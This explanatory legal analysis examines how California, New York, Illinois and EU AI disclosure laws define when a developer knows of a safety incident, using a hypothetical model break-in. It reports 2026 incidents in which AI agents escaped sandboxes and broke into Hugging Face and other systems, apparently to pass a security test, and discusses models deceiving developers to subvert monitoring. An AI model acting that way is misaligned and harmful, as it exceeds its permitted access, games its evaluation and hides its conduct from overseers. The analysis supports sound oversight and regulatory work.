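# What AI developers are taken to know under mandatory safety disclosure laws

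## What does it mean for an AI company to know something?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them are called developers. Mandatory safety disclosure laws require developers to give safety information to a public authority or to the public, an obligation called a disclosure duty. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws, which cover dangerous incidents and developers' own assessments of the risks their models pose.

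Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers have far better access to safety information about their systems than governments do, and that officials cannot choose sensible rules without it. They listed what developers could report, including the results of safety tests, incidents that cause death, injury or damage to infrastructure, and "near misses" in which the harm did not occur. But a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A disclosure duty therefore needs a rule about what the developer counts as knowing. Often that rule also fixes the trigger, which is the event or state of knowledge from which the reporting deadline runs.

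A rule for when a company knows something is hard to write because a company has no mind. Its information is spread among its staff, logs and mailboxes that perhaps nobody has opened, and outside firms that test its models or store its data. A person usually learns something at one moment, but a company may have several candidate moments, weeks apart, and a legal rule has to pick one. Some reporting duties avoid the problem by counting from the event itself. In the 1980s, for example, American banks had fifteen days from any cash transaction above $10,000 to report it. This approach works when a teller hands over the cash, but less well when a model acts during a test that no employee is watching.

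### Four terms

A landlord who lets a flat with a leaking gas boiler can illustrate the terms that lawyers use.

A landlord who visits and smells gas has *actual knowledge* of the leak. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the US Supreme Court said that a person has actual knowledge of a fact only if they are actually aware of it. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, had sued the managers of his pension plans, and his claim faced a shorter time limit if he had actual knowledge of their alleged breach more than three years before suing. The managers had e-mailed him and posted the relevant documents on a website he visited repeatedly, but he testified that he did not remember reading the documents. The justices held unanimously that receiving a document does not amount to knowing its contents, "however close at hand the fact might be". They allowed circumstantial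 evidence of knowledge, and Shnitser's *Opinion analysis* notes that this could include data on how people use electronic disclosures. A developer's access logs could also be evidence, since they may show who opened a file and when.

Suppose the tenant complains of headaches and a strange smell, and the landlord, who suspects the boiler, tells a visiting plumber to leave it alone. This is *wilful blindness*, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately not confirming it. Many laws treat it as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out the American test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). The person must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Neither negligence nor recklessness,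 which means taking a known and unjustified risk, meets the test. A safety team that lets alerts pile up because it is short of staff would not be wilfully blind, but a manager who suspects a break-in and orders the team to leave the alerts unopened very likely would be.

*Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats someone as knowing because they ought to have known it, even if they never suspected it. A landlord who skips the yearly boiler inspection has constructive knowledge of a leak that the inspection would have found. For a company, the usual standard is a reasonable search, meaning the enquiry a careful company would make of the information available to it.

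Whether a law calls for actual or constructive knowledge can depend on a single word. In *Sulyma*, the Supreme Court recalled an earlier holding that "discovery", standing alone in a time limit for lawsuits, covers both what a claimant knew and what a diligent claimant would have known. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings that American states have adopted, limits similar words to actual knowledge. In Oklahoma's version, which PocketLaw reprints, "discover" and "learn" refer "to knowledge rather than to reason to know". A disclosure law that uses "discover" or "learn" without defining it could be read either way.

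The fourth term, *attribution*, concerns whose knowledge counts. If the tenant reports the smell to the landlord's letting agent, and the agent forgets to pass it on, the law will often treat the landlord as knowing about it. An agent here is a person authorised to act for someone else and subject to their control, not an AI agent. A company can know something only through attribution, because only people can be aware of anything.

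### Five circles of information

The information that a rule might count as the developer's knowledge falls into five circles, each wider than the one before.

An AI company's knowledge can be defined more or less broadly. The narrowest definition covers only what senior staff know, such as the directors and the head of safety. A broader one covers what any employee knows. Both are limited to actual knowledge and differ only in whose knowledge is attributed to the company. A third definition adds what nobody has read in the company's own records, such as log files, stored alerts and unopened reports. A fourth adds what the company could learn by asking others, including its contractors, its cloud providers and its evaluators (outside organisations that test its models). The concepts of constructive knowledge and reasonable search apply to what the third and fourth definitions add. The broadest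 definition also includes what only new tests would reveal.

Running new tests differs in kind from examining information a developer already has. When a fact is already in a log or an evaluator's notes, a regulator can later read them and judge whether a careful reader would have found and understood it. If nobody ran a test, there is no record to read, and the result would have depended on the test's design, the number of attempts and partly on chance, since the same model can behave differently in two runs of the same task. The work of searching existing information is also limited, because the information is finite, while a developer can always run one more test. A legislature may well want to require developers to create information by testing, but it then has to specify which tests and how many, because the word "know" does not. Testing can also cause the events that a developer must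 report, as in the case that follows.

### A hypothetical case

The case is invented, and its dates show how far apart the circles can lie.

- **Day 0.** An evaluator is testing a developer's model. During the test the model enters a server that belongs to a stranger. A cloud provider stores the transcript, the record of what the model read, wrote and did in that session.
- **Day 1.** The developer's monitor, a piece of software that reads transcripts and marks suspect ones, flags this transcript. Nobody reads the flag.
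- **Day 3.** An engineer at the evaluator notices what happened.
- **Day 20.** She tells an engineer at the developer.
- **Day 34.** The developer's head of safety concludes that the event is reportable.

| What counts as the developer's knowledge | Day of knowledge |
|---|---|
| What senior staff know | Day 34 at the latest |
| What any employee knows | Day 20 |
| What lies unread in its records | Day 1, plus a reasonable time to read the flag |
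| What it could get by asking others | Day 0 at the earliest, through the stored transcript; day 3 if it asks only the evaluator |
| What only new tests would reveal | No day in the story |

The entry for senior staff is marked "at the latest" because they can know the facts before they conclude that those facts meet a legal definition. If the head of safety heard about the server on day 25 and took nine days to decide, the date is day 25 under a rule based on awareness of the event and day 34 under a rule based on the conclusion. The second rule makes the date depend on how long the developer takes to decide.

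The remark on day 20 might not give the developer knowledge, because courts generally count what employees learn in the course of their work, and this was a conversation between two friends at a wedding. On day 1, no one at the developer is aware of anything. If "actual knowledge" in a disclosure law means what it meant in *Sulyma*, the flag is an unread document and gives the developer no knowledge, even though its own software produced it. Under a reasonable-search rule the flag matters a great deal, though not from the moment it appears, since the justices observed in *Sulyma* that even a diligent person would not know disclosed facts immediately.

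The date on which the developer could find out by asking others depends on whom it asks and what it asks for. The cloud provider has held the transcript since day 0 but probably doesn't know what it contains, so the developer would have to get the file and read it. The evaluator's engineer can answer a question, but only from day 3. Whether her knowledge might count as the developer's even if nobody asks her depends on when one firm's knowledge can be attributed to another.

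New tests have no date because they would not have revealed this event. If run before day 0, they might have shown that the model was inclined to break into servers. A developer can know of such a risk without knowing of any incident.

### Whose knowledge counts inside the company

Even for the developer's own staff, the law has more than one way to attribute what people know to the company. A statute can name the senior people whose awareness counts. The date the company learned something is then fairly easy to prove, but information held up lower in the hierarchy does not count until it reaches them. Alternatively, a court can combine what several employees each know and treat the company as knowing all of it, even if no individual does. American lawyers call this collective knowledge.

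Suppose instead that, by day 10 of the hypothetical case, one employee has seen odd traffic from the test to an outside address, and a colleague in another department has read a stranger's complaint about an intruder at that address. Neither knows that the model broke in, but the two facts together almost prove it. The addition might therefore move the developer's day of knowledge from day 20 to day 10.

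The leading authority for such pooling is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal about the fifteen-day cash reports. On thirty-one occasions a customer, James McDonough, had withdrawn more than $10,000 by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. Because the crime required a wilful failure to report, the prosecution had to show that the bank knew of its obligation. The trial judge told the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew them all. The bank objected that this would convict it of nothing worse than poor internal communications. The appeal judges called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide their work into small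 components and the sum of what the staff know about those components is the company's knowledge.

The ruling supports less than its reputation suggests. The knowledge that the judge allowed the jurors to add up was knowledge of a legal requirement, whereas a developer's problem is more often knowledge of an event. Nor was pooled knowledge enough to convict: the jurors also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown flagrant indifference to its duties. There was also evidence that individuals knew. A former teller testified that a head teller had understood that the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". (The jury nevertheless acquitted both head tellers of aiding the bank's failure to report.)

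Later courts have been wary of pooling employees' knowledge. In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (D.C. Circuit, 2010), the government had sued a contractor, SAIC, under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the government said it had concealed several conflicts of interest that it had undertaken to disclose. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all SAIC's employees knew. The appeal judges set aside the verdict on the false claims because the instruction allowed jurors to find that SAIC knew of a conflict even if no single person was aware of both the contract and the competing work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. They called this "loose constructive knowledge". But they also said that if a company's structure prevents it from learning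 the truth, that may itself prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness, both of which the Act treats as knowledge.

The two decisions interpret different federal statutes, and the False Claims Act carries triple damages, so neither settles how a court would read an AI disclosure law. The D.C. Circuit's criticism is still useful because it identifies pooling as a form of constructive knowledge. A developer whose duty covers only actual knowledge could cite it to dispute the day 10 date. If the duty also covered constructive knowledge, the dispute would hardly arise, since the only question would be whether a careful company would have connected the traffic to the complaint.

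American commercial law has a compromise that avoids pooling. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2007 Minnesota Statutes*, 2007), an organisation's knowledge takes effect for a transaction when it reaches the individual handling that transaction, or when it would have done so had the organisation exercised due diligence. Due diligence means keeping "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information, and reasonable compliance with them. Employees have to pass on only what their regular duties cover, or what they have reason to know would materially affect the transaction. New York's code (New York State Senate) and California's (FindLaw) contain the same rule. The rule governs business transactions, not safety reports. If it applied to the hypothetical case, with the head of safety as the person handling the report, the developer would be taken to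 know from the day on which reasonable routines would have brought the engineer's news to the head of safety, which might be day 21 or 22.

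## What must a developer know under the AI laws already enacted?

The California Legislature passed the first American state law of this kind, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in § 1422 of the state's General Business Law (the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026)). The Illinois General Assembly then enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the duty, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to meet it.

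These laws describe a developer's knowledge with the everyday verbs "discover", "learn" and "become aware". All three most naturally mean actual knowledge, and none of the reporting provisions expressly treats a developer as knowing what a reasonable search would have revealed. The laws also contain some separate duties to look for incidents, which a developer can breach without missing a reporting deadline.

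| Law | Words that start the deadline | Deadline | Duty to look for incidents | Information held by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must write and follow their own method of identifying incidents | No rule, but anyone may report an incident to Cal OES |
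| New York RAISE Act, § 1422 (from 1 January 2027) | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or "learning facts" that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | None in § 1422 | No rule in § 1422, but anyone may report an incident to the state |
| Illinois SB 315, § 15(c) (from 1 January 2027) | "learning facts" that support a reasonable belief in an incident | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | As in California, but only from 1 January 2028 | No rule, but anyone may report an incident to the state |
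| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) (since 2 August 2025) | None | "without undue delay" | Disputed; depends on the meaning of "keep track of" | No rule |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 (signatories only) | "become aware of the involvement of their model" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories must review public sources and consider a list of monitoring methods | Signatories must tell users and other firms how to report incidents |

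None of the reporting provisions specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. They refer to what "a frontier developer" or "the Signatories" discover, learn or become aware of, and leave that question to the general law.

### "Discovering" in California

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The Act defines twelve terms, including ordinary words such as "deploy" and "property", but it does not define "discover". The codified section, which Counsel Stack reprints, has the same wording.

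California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, could argue that "discovery" includes what a diligent developer would have found. The US Supreme Court has read the word that way in time limits for lawsuits, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes. The legislature also declared that timely reports are essential for promptly informing public authorities of risks to public safety. A deadline that starts only when someone reads the relevant file would serve that purpose poorly.

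The Act's other uses of "discover" suggest that it means actual knowledge. A developer that "discovers information" about an incident after its first report may file an amended one, which makes sense only for information it actually has. A developer that "discovers" an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the risk. The comparison with lawsuits is also weakened by a difference in purpose. A time limit that runs from the day a claimant ought to have known the facts protects defendants from stale claims, whereas the same reading of SB 53 would expose a developer to a penalty for not reporting something it didn't know about. A court could adopt that reading, but it would probably want clearer wording in the Act.

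Even if "discovering" means actual knowledge, it is unclear what the developer must have discovered. Three of the four classes of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer might read a transcript in which a model tampered with a log, and the company might then take weeks to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer could be said to discover the incident either when the engineer reads the transcript or when the company decides that the risk has increased.

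The following deadlines assume that the break-in in the hypothetical case met the definition, though a break-in that hurt nobody often would not. If discovery means awareness of the facts, and the engineer's awareness on day 20 counts as the developer's, the report is due on day 35. If discovery means the head of safety's conclusion on day 34, the report is due on day 49. On a constructive reading that allows, say, five days for somebody to read the monitor's flag, the report is due on day 21, one day after someone at the developer first heard of the event.

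Of the two readings that require actual knowledge, counting from awareness of the facts seems better. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Fifteen days is a sensible time to investigate and classify an event, but more than a developer needs to fill in that form. Any rule based on discovery is awkward for the deception class, however, because the deadline falls later the better a model conceals its tampering.

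### Searches that developers prescribe for themselves

SB 53 contains no general duty to search for incidents, but it requires every large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the developer must comply with what it has written. Failing to comply carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report an incident.

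If a developer commits in its framework to having staff read every alert within two days, then leaving the day 1 flag unread until day 20 violates the Act, however "discovering" is interpreted. The Attorney General would have to prove only that the company did not follow its own procedure, not that anyone knew about the break-in.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the procedure. The Act requires the company to describe how it "approaches" identifying incidents, but sets no minimum for how many transcripts staff should read, how quickly or with what tools. A developer that commits to little in its framework is therefore required to do little. It can also weaken a commitment later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Perhaps a very vague framework would not be a "compliant document", but the Act gives courts little basis for judging how specific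 a framework must be.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee accuses. After that briefing, a developer could hardly claim that its leadership was unaware of what the employee had written. But the briefing may come up to three months after the disclosure, while incidents must be reported within 15 days, so the channel doesn't remove the need for a rule about whose knowledge starts that deadline.

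### Assessments and public statements

Two other duties in SB 53 depend on what a developer knows, though neither is written with any of these verbs. Under one, a large developer must summarise for Cal OES "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk created by its internal use of its own models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it notifies to the office. Internal use would include a company's own researchers using an unreleased model to write code.

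The Act says "any" assessment and does not limit this to formal assessments or to those that senior staff have approved, so a study by a single research team seems to count even if the head of safety has never opened it. The Act also does not say who must have carried out the assessment, so it is unclear whether an evaluator's study of internal use counts. This duty does not require developers to make an assessment if none exists. The pressure to make one comes from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages internal-use risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Whether this arrangement gives developers a reason to assess less depends on how much their frameworks commit them to. New York and Illinois have the same duty, except that the state body must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one.

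SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. An exception applies only if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

SB 53 comes closest to a constructive knowledge standard in its requirement of reasonableness. Suppose that on day 10 the hypothetical developer publishes a claim that its safeguards have kept every model inside its test environment. This has been false since day 0, but nobody at the company knows, so the developer can easily show good faith. It would have more trouble showing that the claim was reasonable, because the monitor had flagged the transcript nine days earlier and nobody checked the alerts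 before making such a sweeping claim. A court could find the statement unlawful based on a transcript that no employee had read.

A developer can reduce this risk by making fewer claims, or by limiting them to what it has checked. A large developer still has to make some statements, because it must publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. But it need not volunteer anything about incidents, so the ban on false statements cannot replace a duty to report them.

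Each of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and the penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same 15 days to report an incident, but the Act provides no penalty if they don't.

### "Learning facts" in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the trigger for disclosure looked different at each later stage. In a one-paragraph description for business readers, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarised the June bill as requiring disclosure within 72 hours "after a safety incident has taken place". That wording is too loose to show that the deadline ran regardless of what the developer knew, although read literally it would start the deadline at the incident, and a developer could be late before it knew anything had happened.

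Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that the legislature would pass later. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted the agreed wording, under which the 72 hours would run from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. That wording would have given a developer considerable control over its own deadline. In the hypothetical case, the report would have been due on day 37, three days after the head of safety's conclusion.

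The final text, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is stricter. Under § 1422(3), the 72 hours now run either from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If the engineer's knowledge on day 20 counts as the developer's, and what she heard was detailed enough to establish that belief, the report is due on day 23.

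New York's law joins the two triggers with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier", but the more sensible reading is that the earlier date governs. The determination then matters in the unusual case where a developer declares an incident before it has facts that would support a reasonable belief. A developer might argue instead that meeting either deadline is enough, so that a report on day 37 is in time. On that reading, the fact-based trigger would matter only for a developer that never made a determination, and a developer could always bring a late report within the deadline by making one.

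This trigger requires actual knowledge of the facts but applies an objective test to what they show. An unread flag or a transcript on a cloud provider's server does not start the 72-hour period. That period starts once staff know enough for a reasonable person to believe that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The rule therefore prevents a developer from gaining time by deliberating, but not by leaving its records unread.

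The wording also raises again the question of whether a court can pool what different employees know. By day 10, one employee had learned of the odd traffic and another of the stranger's complaint. If a court combines their knowledge, the report is due on day 13. If one person must know both facts, the deadline does not run from day 10. The plural "facts" helps the state a little, but § 1422 does not settle the question.

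Illinois adopted the New York formula but left out the determination. Under § 15(c) of SB 315, a developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. A developer therefore cannot argue that the deadline started only once it had made an internal decision. Of the three state laws, this one most clearly defines when awareness creates a duty to report.

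Both states kept California's separate 24-hour rule almost word for word, including the verb "discovers", which therefore appears close to "learning" in the same provision. Courts often presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things, so a lawyer could argue that "discovers", unlike "learning", also covers what the developer ought to have found. More likely, the drafters copied one sentence from California and wrote the other themselves. It would also be strange to apply constructive knowledge only to the shortest deadline.

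Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of the Illinois law, including the published framework, as substantially the same as those of California and New York. Illinois developers must report incidents from 1 January 2027, but the framework, which includes the procedure for identifying incidents, becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2028, when a yearly outside audit also begins. During 2027, Illinois will therefore penalise a large developer that learns of an incident and fails to report it, but will not require it to have a method of finding incidents. This gap makes little practical difference to a company that already follows a framework under California law.

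Illinois also requires each large developer to file the names of three contact people with the state. The first is responsible for receiving official inquiries under the Act. If the agency wrote to that person about an incident, the developer would find it hard to deny knowing the letter's contents. But the Act does not make the contact's knowledge count as the company's for all purposes.

Neither state's reporting section mentions what evaluators, cloud providers or customers know. Berman and Oberfield wrote that Hochul's changes would let companies qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled, but Section 1422 has no wording to that effect. The new office within the New York Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and might use that power to say what "learning" requires.

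In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislators originally proposed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the signed version cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025).

### "Become aware" in the European Union

The EU's duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that roughly matches the frontier developers covered by the American laws. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. The provision doesn't refer to what the provider knows or set a deadline in days.

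The Code of Practice fills in both. Independent experts led its drafting, the Commission published it in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU adopts a harmonised standard. Those that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The deadlines below therefore bind signatories, while other developers need only act "without undue delay".

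Commitment 9 of the Code deals with serious incidents. It requires an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an intruder or by the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

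Each period runs from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", so awareness of the incident alone is not enough. If a developer reads in the news that hackers have shut down a waterworks, the two days begin only when it becomes aware that its model was involved. In the hypothetical case, the engineer learns of the incident and the model's part in it together, when she hears on day 20 that the model entered a stranger's server. If her knowledge counts and the breach was serious, the report is due on day 25.

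Signatories must report if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model's involvement led to the harm, so a developer cannot wait for its investigation to prove causation. The Code does not apply the same low threshold to involvement itself, so a developer that suspects a customer used its model in an attack, and decides not to check, is arguably not yet aware of the model's involvement. That looks like wilful blindness, and a court or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, might well treat it as awareness, though the Code does not say so.

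The initial report may be incomplete, so not yet understanding an incident is no excuse for reporting it late. Signatories give the required details "to the best of their knowledge", record which details they do not yet have, and investigate the incident's causes and effects. They update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also have to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, which would help the AI Office work out later what someone could have noticed and when.

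Measure 9.1 comes closer to a duty to search than anything in the American laws. Signatories "will consider" the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5, which include collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults, watching software repositories and known malware for patterns of use, analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring chains of thought that outsiders cannot see. They must also "review other sources of information, such as police and media reports", along with social media, research papers and incident databases. They must help users, third parties and businesses that modify the model or build on it to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

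Under the Code's wording, oddly, a signatory must review public sources such as news reports but need only consider analysing its own logs for signs of a serious incident. Measure 3.5 partly makes up for this by requiring "appropriate" monitoring of a model once it is on the market, though it too treats the individual methods as examples. The gap is wider before release. Commitment 9 covers the whole life of a model, so the duty to track incidents would already apply on day 0 of the hypothetical case even if the model were unreleased. Yet the listed methods are meant for models already on the market, and several of them, such as feedback from end users, are of little use for a model that only an evaluator and the developer's own staff can access.

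### Is "keep track of" a duty to search?

A developer that has not signed the Code is obliged to look for incidents only if the words "keep track of" in Article 55 require it.

One argument for a duty to search starts from the order of the verbs. A developer that documents and reports an incident has already kept track of it, so "keep track of" would add little if it applied only to incidents the developer knew about. The Code supports this reading. According to its tenth recital, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, information leading up to an incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of the event. Developers therefore need processes for tracking and documenting information before any serious incident occurs. Act legal takes this passage to mean that the Commission considers continuous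 tracking essential. The Code also implements "keep track of" through Measure 9.1, whose title refers to the *identification* of serious incidents, which a developer does before it knows of them.

The argument on the other side relies on the AI Act's own explanation of the duty. Under Recital 115, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*, once a model has caused a serious incident, its provider should "without undue delay keep track of the incident". In ordinary English, people keep track of something they have already found. "Without undue delay" also fits a known event better than a permanent search, because a delay has to be measured from a starting point. The Code's recital carries less weight, since it records what the signatories of a voluntary document recognise and cannot change what the Act requires of everyone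 else.

The recital's wording counts against reading "keep track of" as a duty to search all available records. It counts less against a narrower reading, on which a developer must have some working system for noticing incidents and must not let the evidence disappear. Article 55 refers to "serious incidents" in general, not to one that has already happened, and a developer with no means of noticing incidents could hardly claim to be keeping track of them. The narrower reading seems the most likely to survive a challenge. Under it, a developer that deleted its transcripts every night would violate the duty, but one whose staff missed a single flag among thousands probably would not.

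Even a broad duty to search would not bring the reporting deadline forward. If the developer in the hypothetical case should have read the flag by day 6 but didn't, it would have breached its duty to keep track of incidents that day. Under the Code, its five days to report would still run from day 20, when it became aware. A rule of constructive knowledge would start the five days on day 6 and make the report late. An authority that can prove only a poor search has to argue about the quality of the developer's monitoring, which will usually be harder than arguing that it missed a date.

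### The neighbouring rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, it sets a general limit of 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organisation that uses the system in its work) becomes aware of the incident. That phrase, which does not appear in Article 55, could mean that a customer's awareness starts the provider's deadline, even if the provider does not yet know of the incident. It could also refer only to cases in which the deployer makes the report itself.

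The reporting deadline under Article 73 also runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, while the deadline under the Code runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This difference suits the two kinds of company, because the provider of a hiring system will normally hear about an incident because the system failed, while the developer of a general-purpose model may hear of a harm long before anyone connects it to the underlying model.

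The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on Article 73, issued in September 2025, exclude incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. A frontier developer therefore cannot rely on them to define "become aware" under the Code, although the AI Office may be reluctant to give the same words two meanings. For Article 55, the Commission has published a reporting template. The template's fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

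### When the laws apply

SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect under California's ordinary rule on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, through requests for information, access to models or recalls. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The National Law Review has since reported that an amending law, in force from 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little to apply to before then.

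In October 2026, only California's Attorney General and the European Commission can enforce a duty to report incidents under these laws, and the Commission has had its powers for about two months. Official figures do not yet show how developers interpret "discovering". California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

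## When did developers learn of the incidents of 2026?

Until the states publish their first summaries, the best evidence of how quickly developers learn of incidents comes from disclosures by the companies and their victims. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached computer systems outside those companies, often during tests or training. The date of each incident is usually well documented because software logged it at the time, but the date someone at the developer found out is known mostly from the developer's own account.

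When a developer found an incident in stored transcripts, the table lists the date of the incident as the date of the first record. "Unclear" means the evidence cited here does not establish the date.

| Incident | Event | First record | First outsider to know | First person at the developer to know | When authorities or the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but by 30 July | 30 July |
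| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 24 September |
| Meta: outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 24 September |
| OpenAI: use of exposed Hugging Face credentials | 13 and 26 May | Same days | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: use of an exposed access key | 15 May | 15 May | Unclear | 25 May | 16 September |
| OpenAI: German wiki | By June | Unclear | The wiki's moderators, by June | Unclear | By 7 September |
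| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 June | Services Australia, 11 September | 11 August | Government e-mailed 10 September; public 24 September |
| OpenAI: a customer's system at Modal | 9 July | 9 July | Unclear | Unclear | 28 July |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: stray instructions in work summaries | 18 July | 18 July | No outsider involved | 9 August | 16 September |
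| OpenAI: outside chatbot reached during training | 20 September | 20 September | Unclear | 20 September | By 25 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, on AI agents that were supposed to have no internet access. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI said that the agents got out on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July because they expected to find material there that would help them pass the test.

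Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week" and reported it to law enforcement. Its staff could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them, so they did not know whom to warn.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. According to OpenAI, nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the AI agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face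 had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

From 17 July, OpenAI knew of the attack and the two companies were in contact. A duty to follow the news would not have helped, because OpenAI had read the news and asked Hugging Face the wrong question. OpenAI might have learned the truth that day if Hugging Face had already found the server name and mentioned it, though it is unclear when Hugging Face found it. Searching its own records would have been more reliable, because they had held extensive evidence since 11 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 700 AI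 agents that took part in the attack and more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

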